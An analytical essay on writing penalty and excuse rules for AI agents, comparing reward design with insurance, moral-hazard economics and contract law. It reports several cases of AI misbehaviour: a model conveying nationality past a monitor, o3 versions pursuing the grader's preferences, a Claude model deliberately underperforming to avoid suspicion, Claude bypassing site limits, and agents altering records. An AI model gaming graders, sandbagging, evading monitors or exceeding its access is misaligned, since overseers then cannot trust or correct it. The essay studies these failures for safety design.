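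Yudkowsky points out that people often behave this way when a law bans something profitable and they expect no penalty for obeying only its letter. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did the same when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required some ships to stay in the rear as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

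A commenter on Yudkowsky's article accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much, because maximising a goal subject to improvised penalties looks so hopeless that sensible people won't try it. Yudkowsky thinks they may disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a wide range of options. He bets that even agents built around an overseer's approval eventually will.

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment gives each side some support. When any mention of nationality was blocked, the ordinary model conveyed nationality through tone, the nearest unblocked strategy. The model trained with MONA, which relies on an overseer's approval, did not.

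### Learning the rule from its patches

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the indifference methods, is more hopeful about patches. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", then has to add more rules when the robot breaks a blue vase and a red one. Armstrong suggests having the robot treat these rules as examples and learn what they are all meant to prevent. Even the first rule requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

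Armstrong hopes that, with enough varied examples, an agent could infer quite different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. But the agent might learn to manipulate the people who write the examples, and Armstrong leaves open whether designers can prevent this.

Yudkowsky's article gives a reason to doubt that examples will be enough. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. "Weird, low-value method" seems simple to people because they already have the values that define it, but a limited set of examples is unlikely to convey all those values.

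This objection is weaker for language models, which learn what people mean by "poisonous" and "fraud" from human writing and don't need a separate rule for each colour of vase. But an agent can learn the general rule without being rewarded for following it. The loan model could probably have explained why the monitor flagged nationality, but training still rewarded the model for getting the information past the monitor. Armstrong's method would therefore need to use the learned rule to score the agent, and the agent could then search for gaps in it.

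### Charging for every bad outcome

Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove fault, but they normally still have to prove causation. An objective can drop causation as well and deduct 4 points from the delivery agent's score for every late parcel, whatever caused the delay. Enforcing this rule only requires comparing each parcel's delivery time with its deadline, whereas even an anti-concurrent causation clause requires someone to find that the excluded cause contributed to the loss.

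Unlike a flat payment on storm days, basing rewards on the outcome, whatever its cause, gives the agent a reason to prepare for bad luck, for example by sending parcels early when the forecast is bad. Choudhury and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, a shared penalty, on coding agents. It reduced harm but made some agents too cautious.

Too much caution is the main price. Suppose a storm makes every parcel late, and a careful agent's parcels always arrive on time otherwise. If the chance of a storm is p, a careful agent that earns 1 for a punctual parcel and loses 4 for a late one can expect:

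(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

If storms are not excused, the expected score is negative when the forecast chance of a storm, p, is more than 20%. An agent that can decline parcels for a score of 0 would then decline every parcel, although most customers would prefer a late parcel to none. With storms excused, the expected score is 1 − p, and the agent keeps accepting parcels.

Deducting 4 points for each declined parcel would solve this, but someone would have to specify which parcels the agent should have accepted. The designer also cannot simply extend the deduction to everything bad that happens nearby, because an agent that lost points for other carriers' late parcels would have a reason to take control of those carriers. Turner calls this behaviour clinginess.

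### What it costs to charge people for luck

Economists have studied the other price of strict liability, which is that the agent pays for bad luck. In their models the "agent" is usually a person working for someone who can't fully observe the work. The central result, from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, is now known as the informativeness principle. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, states it in terms of a result x and an additional signal y, such as a weather report. The signal can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what x already provides. It is worthless if the probabilities factor like this, where e is the agent's effort:

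f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

In other words, once the employer knows the result, effort makes no difference to how likely the signal is.

For example, suppose a human courier works where storms strike one day in five and make every parcel late. On other days a careful courier is always punctual, and a careless one is late half the time. The courier values pay of £w at √w, so each extra pound is worth less than the last. This is risk aversion. Taking care costs the courier 4 of the same units, and another job would be worth 6. The cheapest contracts that make care worthwhile are:

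| Contract | On time | Late in a storm | Late without a storm | Average pay of a careful courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes account of storms | £100 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Ignores storms | £144 | £4 | £4 | £116 |

A careful courier's net benefit is 6 under both contracts. If storms are excused, it is √100 − 4. If they are not, it is 0.8 × √144 + 0.2 × √4 − 4. The employer pays £16 more on average when storms are not excused. This makes nobody better off, because the extra pay only compensates the courier for bearing the risk of the weather.

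The weather report is useful here because the weather affects how strongly lateness indicates carelessness. Across all weather, a careless courier is three times as likely to be late as a careful one (60% against 20%). Lateness is no evidence of carelessness in a storm, when both are certain to be late, but it proves carelessness on a dry day, when only careless couriers are late.

The employer needs to know only whether there was a storm, and nobody has to decide whether it caused the lateness. If the parcel might also have sat in the depot after the storm cleared, a log of departure times would also be informative. Holmström adds in his lecture that other workers' results can serve the same purpose. If every courier in town was late that day, one courier's lateness is weak evidence of carelessness. Holmström's principle therefore supports taking account of outside events, but it doesn't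 support testing whether they caused the outcome.

The lecture also warns against removing luck completely. Comparing people who work together can damage their cooperation or encourage collusion. Removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that a contract's gain from more precise signals falls towards zero as the agency problem, the conflict between the worker's interests and the employer's, gets weaker. They suggest that this might justify paying people for luck. For instance, if care cost the courier only 1 unit and the other job were worth 9, ignoring storms would cost the employer an extra £1 instead of £16.

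### Luck in a trained system

The courier's £16 depends entirely on risk aversion. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions, and Holmstrom (1979) therefore assumes a risk-averse agent. Suppose the courier cares only about average pay, care costs £40 and the other job pays £60. The employer can then ignore storms and pay £120 for punctual parcels and £20 for late ones, which again costs £100 on average.

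Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise its average reward, so the agent doesn't need compensation for risk. Economists' main objection to letting rewards depend on luck therefore doesn't apply. But luck still adds noise to the training signal, which makes it harder to tell good behaviour from bad.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the same weather, with delivery agents that behave like the careful and careless couriers and earn 1 for a punctual parcel. The last column of the table gives the number of deliveries of each kind that designers need to estimate the difference in average score with a standard error of 0.2:

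| Scoring rule | Careful agent's average | Careless agent's average | Deliveries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 for every late parcel | 0 | −2 | 250 |
| −4 for a late parcel, but 0 in a storm | 0.8 | −1.2 | 138 |
| −4 for every late parcel, comparing both agents in the same weather | 0 | −2 | 150 |

The careful agent scores 2 points more on average under every rule, so all three favour care equally. Penalising agents for storm delays nearly doubles the number of deliveries needed to tell the agents apart, but comparing them in the same weather removes most of that increase. In a simulator, designers can do this by repeating the same random events for each agent. They can then use other agents' results to filter out luck, as Holmström suggests for people, without having to determine what caused any particular delay.

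The case for an exclusion is much weaker in training than in a contract with a person. Within training, it is stronger when data are expensive, or when unlucky events are so rare and severe that a few of them account for most of the training signal. The people responsible for the agent may also be risk-averse. A small company that had to pay for every loss involving its agent would want insurance, and the policy would probably contain exclusions.

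### A fixed share

A designer can reduce the effect of luck by penalizing the agent for the same fraction of every loss. If the fraction is a quarter, the delivery agent loses 1 point instead of 4 for each late parcel. When the probability of a storm is p, a careful agent can then expect (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, points from a parcel, so it declines parcels only when a storm is more likely than not.

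The quarter share weakens the agent's incentive to take care. With storms one day in five, the careful agent now scores 0.6 on average and the careless one −0.2, a difference of 0.8 instead of 2. If taking care lowers the agent's score by 1 point because it has time for fewer parcels, it would take care under the full charge but not under the quarter share.

Someone also has to choose the share. Suppose a comparison of stormy and dry days suggests that bad weather accounts for three quarters of late parcels. Charging the agent a quarter of each loss would then be right on average, and the general effect of storms is much easier to establish than the cause of one delay. The market-share rule for DES works similarly. But the share is based on past behaviour, so if the agent becomes careless and causes half of the late parcels, the rule still charges it only a quarter of each loss until someone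 updates the share.

Insurers use a related rule when they charge a deductible, a fixed amount that the policyholder pays towards each claim. In Holmström's example, a homeowner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does. The best policy then charges a deductible for any break-in and covers the rest, because the insurer learns nothing more about the precautions from the amount of damage. An agent's objective could likewise subtract a fixed penalty for each accident. This would work badly if the agent could limit the damage once an accident had started, because the penalty would be the same whether or not it did.

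### Judging conduct instead of results

A conduct rule forbids or requires an act regardless of the consequences. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published in September for public consultation, takes this approach. *THE Journal* reported that month that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it also bans helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations and trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft had not yet used these principles in training, and planned to revise them towards the end of 2026 and use them to guide its models from 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet about how well they work.

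Under a carve-out clause, an agent that broke into a server and then finished its task could argue that it would have finished anyway. A conduct rule makes that argument irrelevant because it penalizes the break-in whether or not it helped, and it also penalizes failed attempts.

A designer can also set a penalty large enough to deter the act. Suppose a fraud earns a sales agent 10 points and the overseer detects one fraud in four. A clause that only cancels the profit from detected frauds still leaves the agent with an average gain of 7.5 points per fraud. If the agent instead keeps the profit but loses points for each detected fraud, any penalty above 40 points makes fraud unprofitable. Penalizing each act separately is better than cancelling the whole year's bonus, since an agent that lost its bonus in January would have no reason to avoid a second fraud in February.

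Holmstrom's 1979 paper supports conduct rules where they are feasible. An employer who can observe a worker's actions can penalise the wrong ones directly, so the worker's pay doesn't have to depend on luck. Fully observing human work is usually impossible or far too expensive. Observing an AI agent may be cheaper because its operator can record every command it issues, but the record doesn't always show what the commands were for.

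The draft's rule about failing a task is broader than a list of bans, because it covers workarounds nobody has thought of. But someone still has to decide whether an unusual solution is a workaround or a clever way to do the job. The rule will also make some useful tasks fail, as happened when Choudhury and colleagues told coding agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed.

Conduct rules also miss harm that an agent does through permitted acts. A delivery agent that must send every parcel by 9:00 can meet the deadline and still send a parcel down a road it knows is closed. A sales agent that may not make false statements can mislead a customer with a selection of true ones. The loan model likewise conveyed nationality without mentioning it. A penalty for late parcels would cover the first case, and a penalty for customers' losses might cover the second. A designer could instead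 add a general duty to take reasonable care, but someone would then have to judge each case, as courts do with negligence.

Yudkowsky would have designers allow only the kinds of strategy they had approved, instead of allowing everything that isn't on a growing list of bans. A sales agent, for example, might be limited to product descriptions that a person had checked, which would stop it from inventing misleading ones. It could still mislead customers by choosing which approved descriptions to show them, and it couldn't answer a question that the descriptions didn't cover.

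## Can an agent arrange the causes in its own favour?

An agent that may use only approved strategies can still choose among them for the wrong reason. Suppose the delivery agent has two approved roads. On the safe road it can carry one parcel a day, which is late 5% of the time. On the mountain road it can carry two, but there is a 40% chance of a storm that makes both late. Without a storm, each is late 5% of the time. The agent still earns 1 for each parcel that arrives on time and loses 4 for each late one.

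A parcel with a 5% chance of being late is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points. On a clear day the mountain road earns twice that, and 60% of days are clear, so it averages 0.90 if the agent isn't penalised for storm delays. If it is penalised, each storm subtracts 8 points and the average falls by 3.2.

| Road | Late parcels a day | Score with storm delays excused | Score with no excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
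| Safe | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mountain | 0.86 | 0.90 | −2.30 |

Under "−4 unless the storm caused it", the agent takes the mountain road, and the average number of late parcels rises from 0.05 to 0.86 a day. Punctual parcels also rise, from 0.95 to 1.14. But a designer who thinks one late parcel cancels out the benefit of four punctual ones wouldn't accept 0.81 more late parcels in exchange for 0.19 more punctual ones.

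The storm does cause these delays, so a better definition of cause or a more careful judge would excuse them too. The example also doesn't depend on an unusually stormy road. If the chance of a storm is p, the mountain road earns 1.5(1 − p) with the excuse and 1.5(1 − p) − 8p without it. It beats the safe road whenever p is below 50% with the excuse, but only when p is below about 8% without it. Between those two values, the excuse leads the agent to take the mountain road even though the safe road is better once storm delays are counted.

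### What an excuse is worth

A clause that excuses some losses raises each option's score by the average penalty it cancels. That increase is 0.4 × 2 × 4 = 3.2 points a day for the mountain road and zero for the safe road. The clause distorts the agent's choice when it raises one option's score more than another's.

An exclusion therefore avoids distorting the agent's choice only if the agent cannot influence either whether the excluded cause occurs or whether anyone finds that it did. The delivery agent cannot control the weather, but it can still influence whether a storm causes the outcome, because it decides whether its parcels are on the mountain when the storm arrives.

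The second half of the condition matters most when a clause cancels a gain. The sales agent whose overseer detects one fraud in four keeps an average of 7.5 of the 10 points from each fraud. Halving the chance of detection would raise that to 8.75, so the agent has a reason to keep poor records even if it commits no more frauds. An agent that wants an excuse instead gains by leaving evidence of the excluded cause, or by making an innocent party one of the causes.

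Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose the designer cancels all penalties on any day with a storm in the mountains, wherever the agent is. The agent can't influence whether there is a storm, but by choosing a road it controls how much it has at stake when the excuse applies. The excuse is worth 3.2 points on the mountain road, where a storm delays two parcels, and only 0.08 on the safe road, where it cancels the occasional ordinary penalty. The mountain road therefore still scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.83.

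### Discounting luck during training

Reinforcement learning has a way to discount luck that avoids this last problem, though it needs a similar condition. A common family of training methods makes the agent more likely to repeat an action if the result beat a baseline, the score it could expect in that situation, and less likely if the result fell short. Luck makes this signal unreliable. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her partner Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal.

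If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, Alice could expect about 0 before the game, so after the win, ordinary training rewards all her mistakes. Including Megan's skill in the baseline fixes this. With such a strong partner, Alice could expect close to +1, so the win is almost no evidence of how well she played.

Write G for the result, x for the situation when the agent acted, and Φ for information that became available later, such as Megan's skill. The training signal is then:

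G − V(x, Φ)

where V is the average result given x and Φ. Mesnard and colleagues prove that training with this signal still pushes the agent in the right direction on average, and that the signal is no noisier than before, provided Φ is independent of the agent's action given x. Megan was already a strong player before Alice touched the ball, so her skill qualifies.

The delivery example shows what happens when the information does depend on the action. Suppose the agent currently takes each road half the time and loses reward for every late parcel. The table gives the average training signal for each road under three baselines. A positive signal makes the agent more likely to take that road.

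| What the baseline takes into account | Safe road | Mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's average score | +1.53 | −1.53 |
| Whether there was a storm in the mountains | +1.53 | −1.53 |
| Whether a storm delayed the agent's own parcels | −0.28 | +0.28 |

The first two baselines correctly favour the safe road. The third favours the mountain road, even though nobody has excused any penalty. When a storm has delayed the agent's parcels, the agent must have taken the mountain road, so the baseline is −8, the signal is 0, and the agent learns nothing from its worst days. On all other days the mountain road earns 1.5 and the safe road 0.75, so training pushes the agent towards the mountain road.

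Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for later information that isn't independent of the agent's action. It multiplies the baseline by the action's probability before the agent acted, divided by its probability given that information. This works only if the information doesn't rule out any action the agent might have taken. A storm delay rules out the safe road, so the correction can't be used here. Where it can be used, it can add enough noise to cancel the benefit.

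A designer who wants to allow for storms should therefore use a weather record that doesn't depend on where the agent went, and subtract the average score for that weather instead of cancelling the penalty. It is hard to know which information is independent of the agent. Readings from a mountain weather station clearly are, but a record of how many roads were congested may not be if the agent runs half the vans in town. Mesnard and colleagues train a system to extract suitable information from each episode, so designers don't have to choose it by hand. The training includes a constraint that this information must not reveal the agent's action.

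### Causes that a party brings on itself

Lawyers deal with the same problem by refusing an excuse to a party that brought about the excluded cause. Under the UK's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an insurer isn't liable for a loss attributable to the policyholder's wilful misconduct. Owners who deliberately sink their own ship can't collect on the policy, even though the ship sank because seawater flooded it.

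Commercial contracts often include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events such as war or strikes prevent it from performing. The English Court of Appeal considered the limits of this excuse in *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), usually known as *The Super Servant Two*. In 1980 the carrier Wijsmuller agreed to transport Lauritzen's drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea on either of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It intended to use the second, but that barge sank in the Zaire River in January 1981 while unloading another rig. Wijsmuller had booked the first barge for other customers, and told Lauritzen that it would use neither. The rig travelled by another barge and a tug instead, which cost both companies money, and each claimed its losses from the other.

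Wijsmuller relied first on a clause that let it cancel because of force majeure, "perils or danger and accidents of the sea", and many other events. Lauritzen alleged that Wijsmuller's carelessness had sunk the barge. Nobody had yet investigated this, so the court had to decide what would follow if it were true. Lord Justice Bingham accepted that the words were wide enough to cover a careless sinking. But most of the listed events, such as wars and the closure of canals, were beyond Wijsmuller's control, so he read the whole clause as limited to events of that kind. Wijsmuller therefore could not cancel if its carelessness had caused the sinking. Its lawyer did not argue that it could have cancelled after sinking the barge on purpose.

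Wijsmuller's other defence was frustration, a doctrine that ends a contract when an outside event makes performance impossible or radically different. It failed even assuming that nobody was to blame for the sinking. *Super Servant One* was still afloat, but Wijsmuller chose to use it for other customers. According to CaseMine's summary of the judgment, *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, that choice broke the chain of causation. The court saw the choice, not the sinking, as the reason the rig stayed in Japan.

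The but-for test doesn't support this distinction, because both events were necessary. If the barge hadn't sunk, the rig would have travelled on it, and if Wijsmuller had chosen differently, the rig would have travelled on the other barge. The result also seems harsh, because one barge could not do the work of two and some customer was bound to lose. McKendrick, in *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, points out that under the trial judge's similar reasoning, a supplier hit by a partial shortage will probably be in breach of contract with every customer it leaves short. A supplier can avoid this by writing its own clause, as Wijsmuller did. Its clause let it cancel if the sinking was not its fault, although the doctrine of frustration did not.

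### A second causal question

A drafter could borrow this rule and write "−4 unless the storm caused it and the agent did not bring the storm delay on itself". This would cover the crudest schemes, such as parking a van in the path of an avalanche. It might also cover the mountain road, depending on which of the agent's choices count as bringing the delay on itself.

If the choice of road counts, the agent brought every storm delay on itself, because it could have taken the safe road. It never gets the excuse, and the mountain road scores −2.30, the same as with no clause. If only the agent's driving counts, it always gets the excuse, and the mountain road scores 0.90. The added words leave the dispute about causes unsettled, and it is now about the choice that exposed the parcels to the storm instead of the storm itself.

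Phang (1992), in *Frustration in English Law*, argues that the whole doctrine should depend on reasonable control. A party would have no excuse if the event was within its reasonable control and it let the event happen anyway. Courts would then decide what the party could have prevented, which is often easier than deciding which event was the real cause. But they would still have to define "reasonable". In *The Super Servant Two*, Bingham denied Wijsmuller the excuse for any event that "would not have occurred" if Wijsmuller had taken reasonable care, which combines the but-for test with a standard of conduct.

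In the delivery example, it is easy to calculate that the mountain road is reasonable when the chance of a storm is below about 8%. If the designer excused storm delays only when a public forecast was below that figure, the agent would choose correctly. But if the designer guessed 20%, the agent would again find the nearest unblocked strategy and take the mountain road every day the forecast was between 8% and 20%.

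However, a designer who knows enough to calculate the 8% threshold has little need for the excuse. An agent penalised for every late parcel will find the same threshold by itself, as long as it maximises only its average score. Designers would need a general phrase like "reasonable control" only where they can't list the agent's options in advance, and then somebody has to judge each case. The judge also has to look at other people's choices, because the agent can get round a rule about what it brings on itself by scapegoating.

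Contracts between people work better than this suggests, partly because the parties usually have more at stake than the excuse. Wijsmuller had no reason to sink its own barge to escape one contract. The delivery agent loses nothing in a storm, but a designer can change that by making it bear a small part of each excused loss, like the deductible on an insurance policy. If the agent loses 0.2 points for each storm delay, instead of the full 4, the mountain road's expected score falls from 0.90 to 0.74, just below the safe road's.

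This remedy is easy to apply, and nobody has to decide whether the agent brought the delay on itself. But the right charge depends on how much the agent stands to gain by risking a delay. If the agent could carry three parcels on the mountain road, that route would score 1.35 with the excuse, and the charge would have to exceed 0.5 points per storm delay to make the safe road better. An agent with many options will eventually find one for which the charge is too small.

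### Whether current agents would do it

An agent can take the mountain road without being dishonest or even understanding the clause, because training strengthens whichever choice scores better. To influence the finding, however, the agent must have some idea of how its overseers reach it, and must care more about the finding than about what they intended.

There is good evidence that training can produce models like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They asked whether the models were trying to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, or to do what OpenAI intended. Because both aims usually produce the same behaviour, the researchers trained copies of each model on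 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed.

They then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
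|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is striking because the later version had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents. The model kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A model like this would probably treat "no reward for profit by fraud" as "no reward for profit that the grader attributes to fraud", and it might behave perfectly as long as it expected the grader to notice the fraud.

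The same tendency appeared in harmless choices of programming style. During the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between other authorities changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

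These results apply to models without safety training, on coding tasks, with beliefs the researchers had implanted. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises. None of the tasks involved a rule about causes. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a model came closer to arranging a finding. A Claude Mythos model had gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to see, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

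An agent could also influence a decision about what caused a loss by tampering with the records the overseer uses. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes case studies in which an agent altered records or mislabelled a transcript. Researchers designed these simulations to look for such failures, so they show that models can tamper with records, but not that this is common.

Evidence from actual use is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved data that required an access token or a fee. In others, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)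 reports that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle would probably treat an exclusion the same way. But getting past a limit to finish a task is different from arranging evidence about why something happened, and Anthropic doesn't report that Claude arranged evidence in the October cases. In a September assessment of separate and more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The October cases also include only things that went wrong. Without knowing how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, nobody can use them to calculate how often an agent would exploit an exclusion.

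## Can the cause be established after the event?

Even if an agent doesn't tamper with the evidence, the overseer still has to work out what would have happened without X. This could be done by people, by a language model that reads the record, or by software that reruns the events from a record made for that purpose. Researchers tested all three in 2025 and 2026.

### People

If Hart and Honoré are right that courts rely on everyday ideas of cause, an overseer could ask ordinary people what caused a loss. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people answer when an AI is one of the causes. Participants in the UK and the US read an invented story about a user, an AI system and a theft of millions of dollars from a bank. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses. They also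 rated how likely the losses would have been without the user, and without the AI, which is a version of the but-for test.

In the first study, the user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack bank accounts. The AI scored 80 as a cause and the user 42. Later studies changed who chose the method, then swapped the two roles:

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank and does it | 51 | 80 |
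| The human tells the AI to hack the bank, and the AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack the bank and does it | 93 | 27 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the bank, and the human does it | 84 | 56 |

The but-for test doesn't explain these ratings. When the human told the AI to hack the bank, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, yet they rated the human 20 points higher. They seem to have cared more about who freely chose the theft. When both the human and the AI intended the theft, participants rated the human higher, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

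This would be a dangerous standard for training an agent. An AI that steals after a vague request scores 80, but one that makes the same request to a human who then steals scores only 27. If overseers penalised an agent according to how far people thought it had caused a loss, the agent would gain by scapegoating, which here means getting a human to choose and carry out the harmful step.

The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In one version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had skipped security tests that might have predicted the theft. Participants gave the developer 82, and the AI's score didn't change significantly. The user's score fell from 51 to 38, even though the user behaved worse in this version, leaving the AI unsupervised and going shopping. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that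 carried it out. The user's score fell to 25, although the user had done nothing different.

A party to a dispute could therefore reduce its apparent share by bringing in another actor, or by describing one actor as two. Exact definitions of cause have a similar weakness, because the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. But the modeller must at least list them.

Participants also disagreed widely. In the first study, the standard deviation of the user's score was 33 points, so an overseer would need a panel for each verdict. The task was also easy, because the story described exactly what everyone had done. The results show how people choose between known causes, but don't measure how well they can discover causes from evidence.

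### Language models as judges

Agents can produce records far faster than people can read them, so researchers have tried to automate the reading. In the standard test, a program reads the transcript of a task that one or more agents failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the problem as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Naming the responsible agent is easier, since a program can choose the wrong step but still the right agent.

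The best-known test is Who&When, a set of 184 labelled transcripts that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to Du and Chen (2026) in *Audita*.

Scores have risen since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from August, describes a method that first maps how the steps of a task influenced each other. The table compares its results with the step scores that Zhang and colleagues originally reported, which come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026):

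| Transcripts from | Right step, 2025 | Right step, 2026 | Right agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents that an algorithm put together | 25.5% | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Teams of agents that people designed | 8.8% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

An earlier method, CHIEF, scores higher at naming the agent in the second group (72.4%). The new method got its scores without seeing the correct answer to the task, which matters because overseers often don't have that answer in practice, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

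Better models may not close the rest of the gap. In the first group, the new method found the right step 55.2% of the time with Opus-5 and 54.0% with the much older Sonnet-4. The labels may be part of the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites several studies arguing that asking for a single decisive step often makes no sense. It also warns that a program can score well partly by learning where in a transcript the labelled step tends to be. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When transcripts, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent during the decisive error, but the error is labelled as a different agent's.

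A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has not removed this difficulty. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used its 1,750 text-only, multi-agent cases and left out the single-agent ones, where scores are already close to the maximum. It kept only transcripts with a single error, so its scores are of little use for judging concurrent causes, which produce most disputes about carve-out clauses.

Suppose an overseer takes 4 points from whichever agent the judge names, and the judge is right 71% of the time. The agent at fault then loses 2.84 points on average, and innocent agents lose 1.16 between them. If the mistakes are random, training still favours careful agents, but more slowly. But if the judge tends to blame, say, whichever agent acted last, every agent has a reason to hand over its work before the failure becomes visible.

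### A record made for the purpose

Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs make poor evidence, because nobody can use them to prove who made each entry, what the true sequence was or whether someone has removed anything. Their audit system, Audita, combines a more secure record with an exact definition of cause. It works in six steps:

1. Each agent signs every message with its own cryptographic key. The message cites the earlier messages that prompted it and states the effect it should have. The system regularly seals the record, so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion.
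2. After an incident, an investigator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The program follows the citations back from that outcome and collects the messages that led to it. It also lists any message that an agent had a duty to send but didn't.
3. The program checks whether each command's stated effect happened and reached the outcome. It discards commands that never took effect, for instance because a supervisor stopped the robot in time.
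4. It applies the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages and omissions, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility.
5. It reruns the events without each supposed cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set amount.
6. It makes separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and was also a cause.

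Separate findings are better than a single verdict, because an agent can break a rule without affecting the result, or cause harm without breaking any rule. But the system gives an odd result for the late parcel, because its model has variables for messages and omissions but not for the weather. A rerun in which the parcel leaves at 9:00 would still include the storm, and the parcel would still be late. The program would therefore report that the agent's two-hour delay breached a duty but caused nothing. If another agent had closed the road instead of a storm, each agent would have a degree of 1/2 and the delivery agent would be culpable. To treat the two cases alike, a drafter would have to give the storm its own variable.

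### How accurate the verdicts are

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and compared each method's verdict with the correct degrees of responsibility. A lower error is better:

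| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one possible cause at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without findings on duty | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

This large improvement partly reflects how Du and Chen defined the right verdict. They calculated it from the same definition of responsibility and the same duties that Audita uses. By that standard, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility in 138 of the 145 incidents, so a judge limited to one culprit was bound to do badly. Without its findings on duty, Audita did no better than the method of removing one cause at a time. The experiment shows that Audita applies its own standard accurately, which is useful if the parties have agreed on that standard.

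The advantage also depends on being able to rerun events. On Who&When, which provides only transcripts, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

Du and Chen also built simulated factory accidents, for which they could calculate responsibility exactly. In 300 of them, an outside event caused the accident and no agent was responsible. Audita never blamed an agent in these cases, but the language-model judges did every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges were also poor at noticing omissions. When a worker was hurt because nobody had ordered a machine to stop, they blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of suspects included the agent that should have given the order.

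These judges all used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model far behind the best ones of late 2026, and a current model might be more willing to answer "NONE". But one of the tests was impossible for any model to solve from the transcript alone. It used pairs of accidents with identical transcripts, where a second dangerous command took effect in one accident but not in the other, because the machine was locked. A judge that reads only the transcript must give both accidents the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

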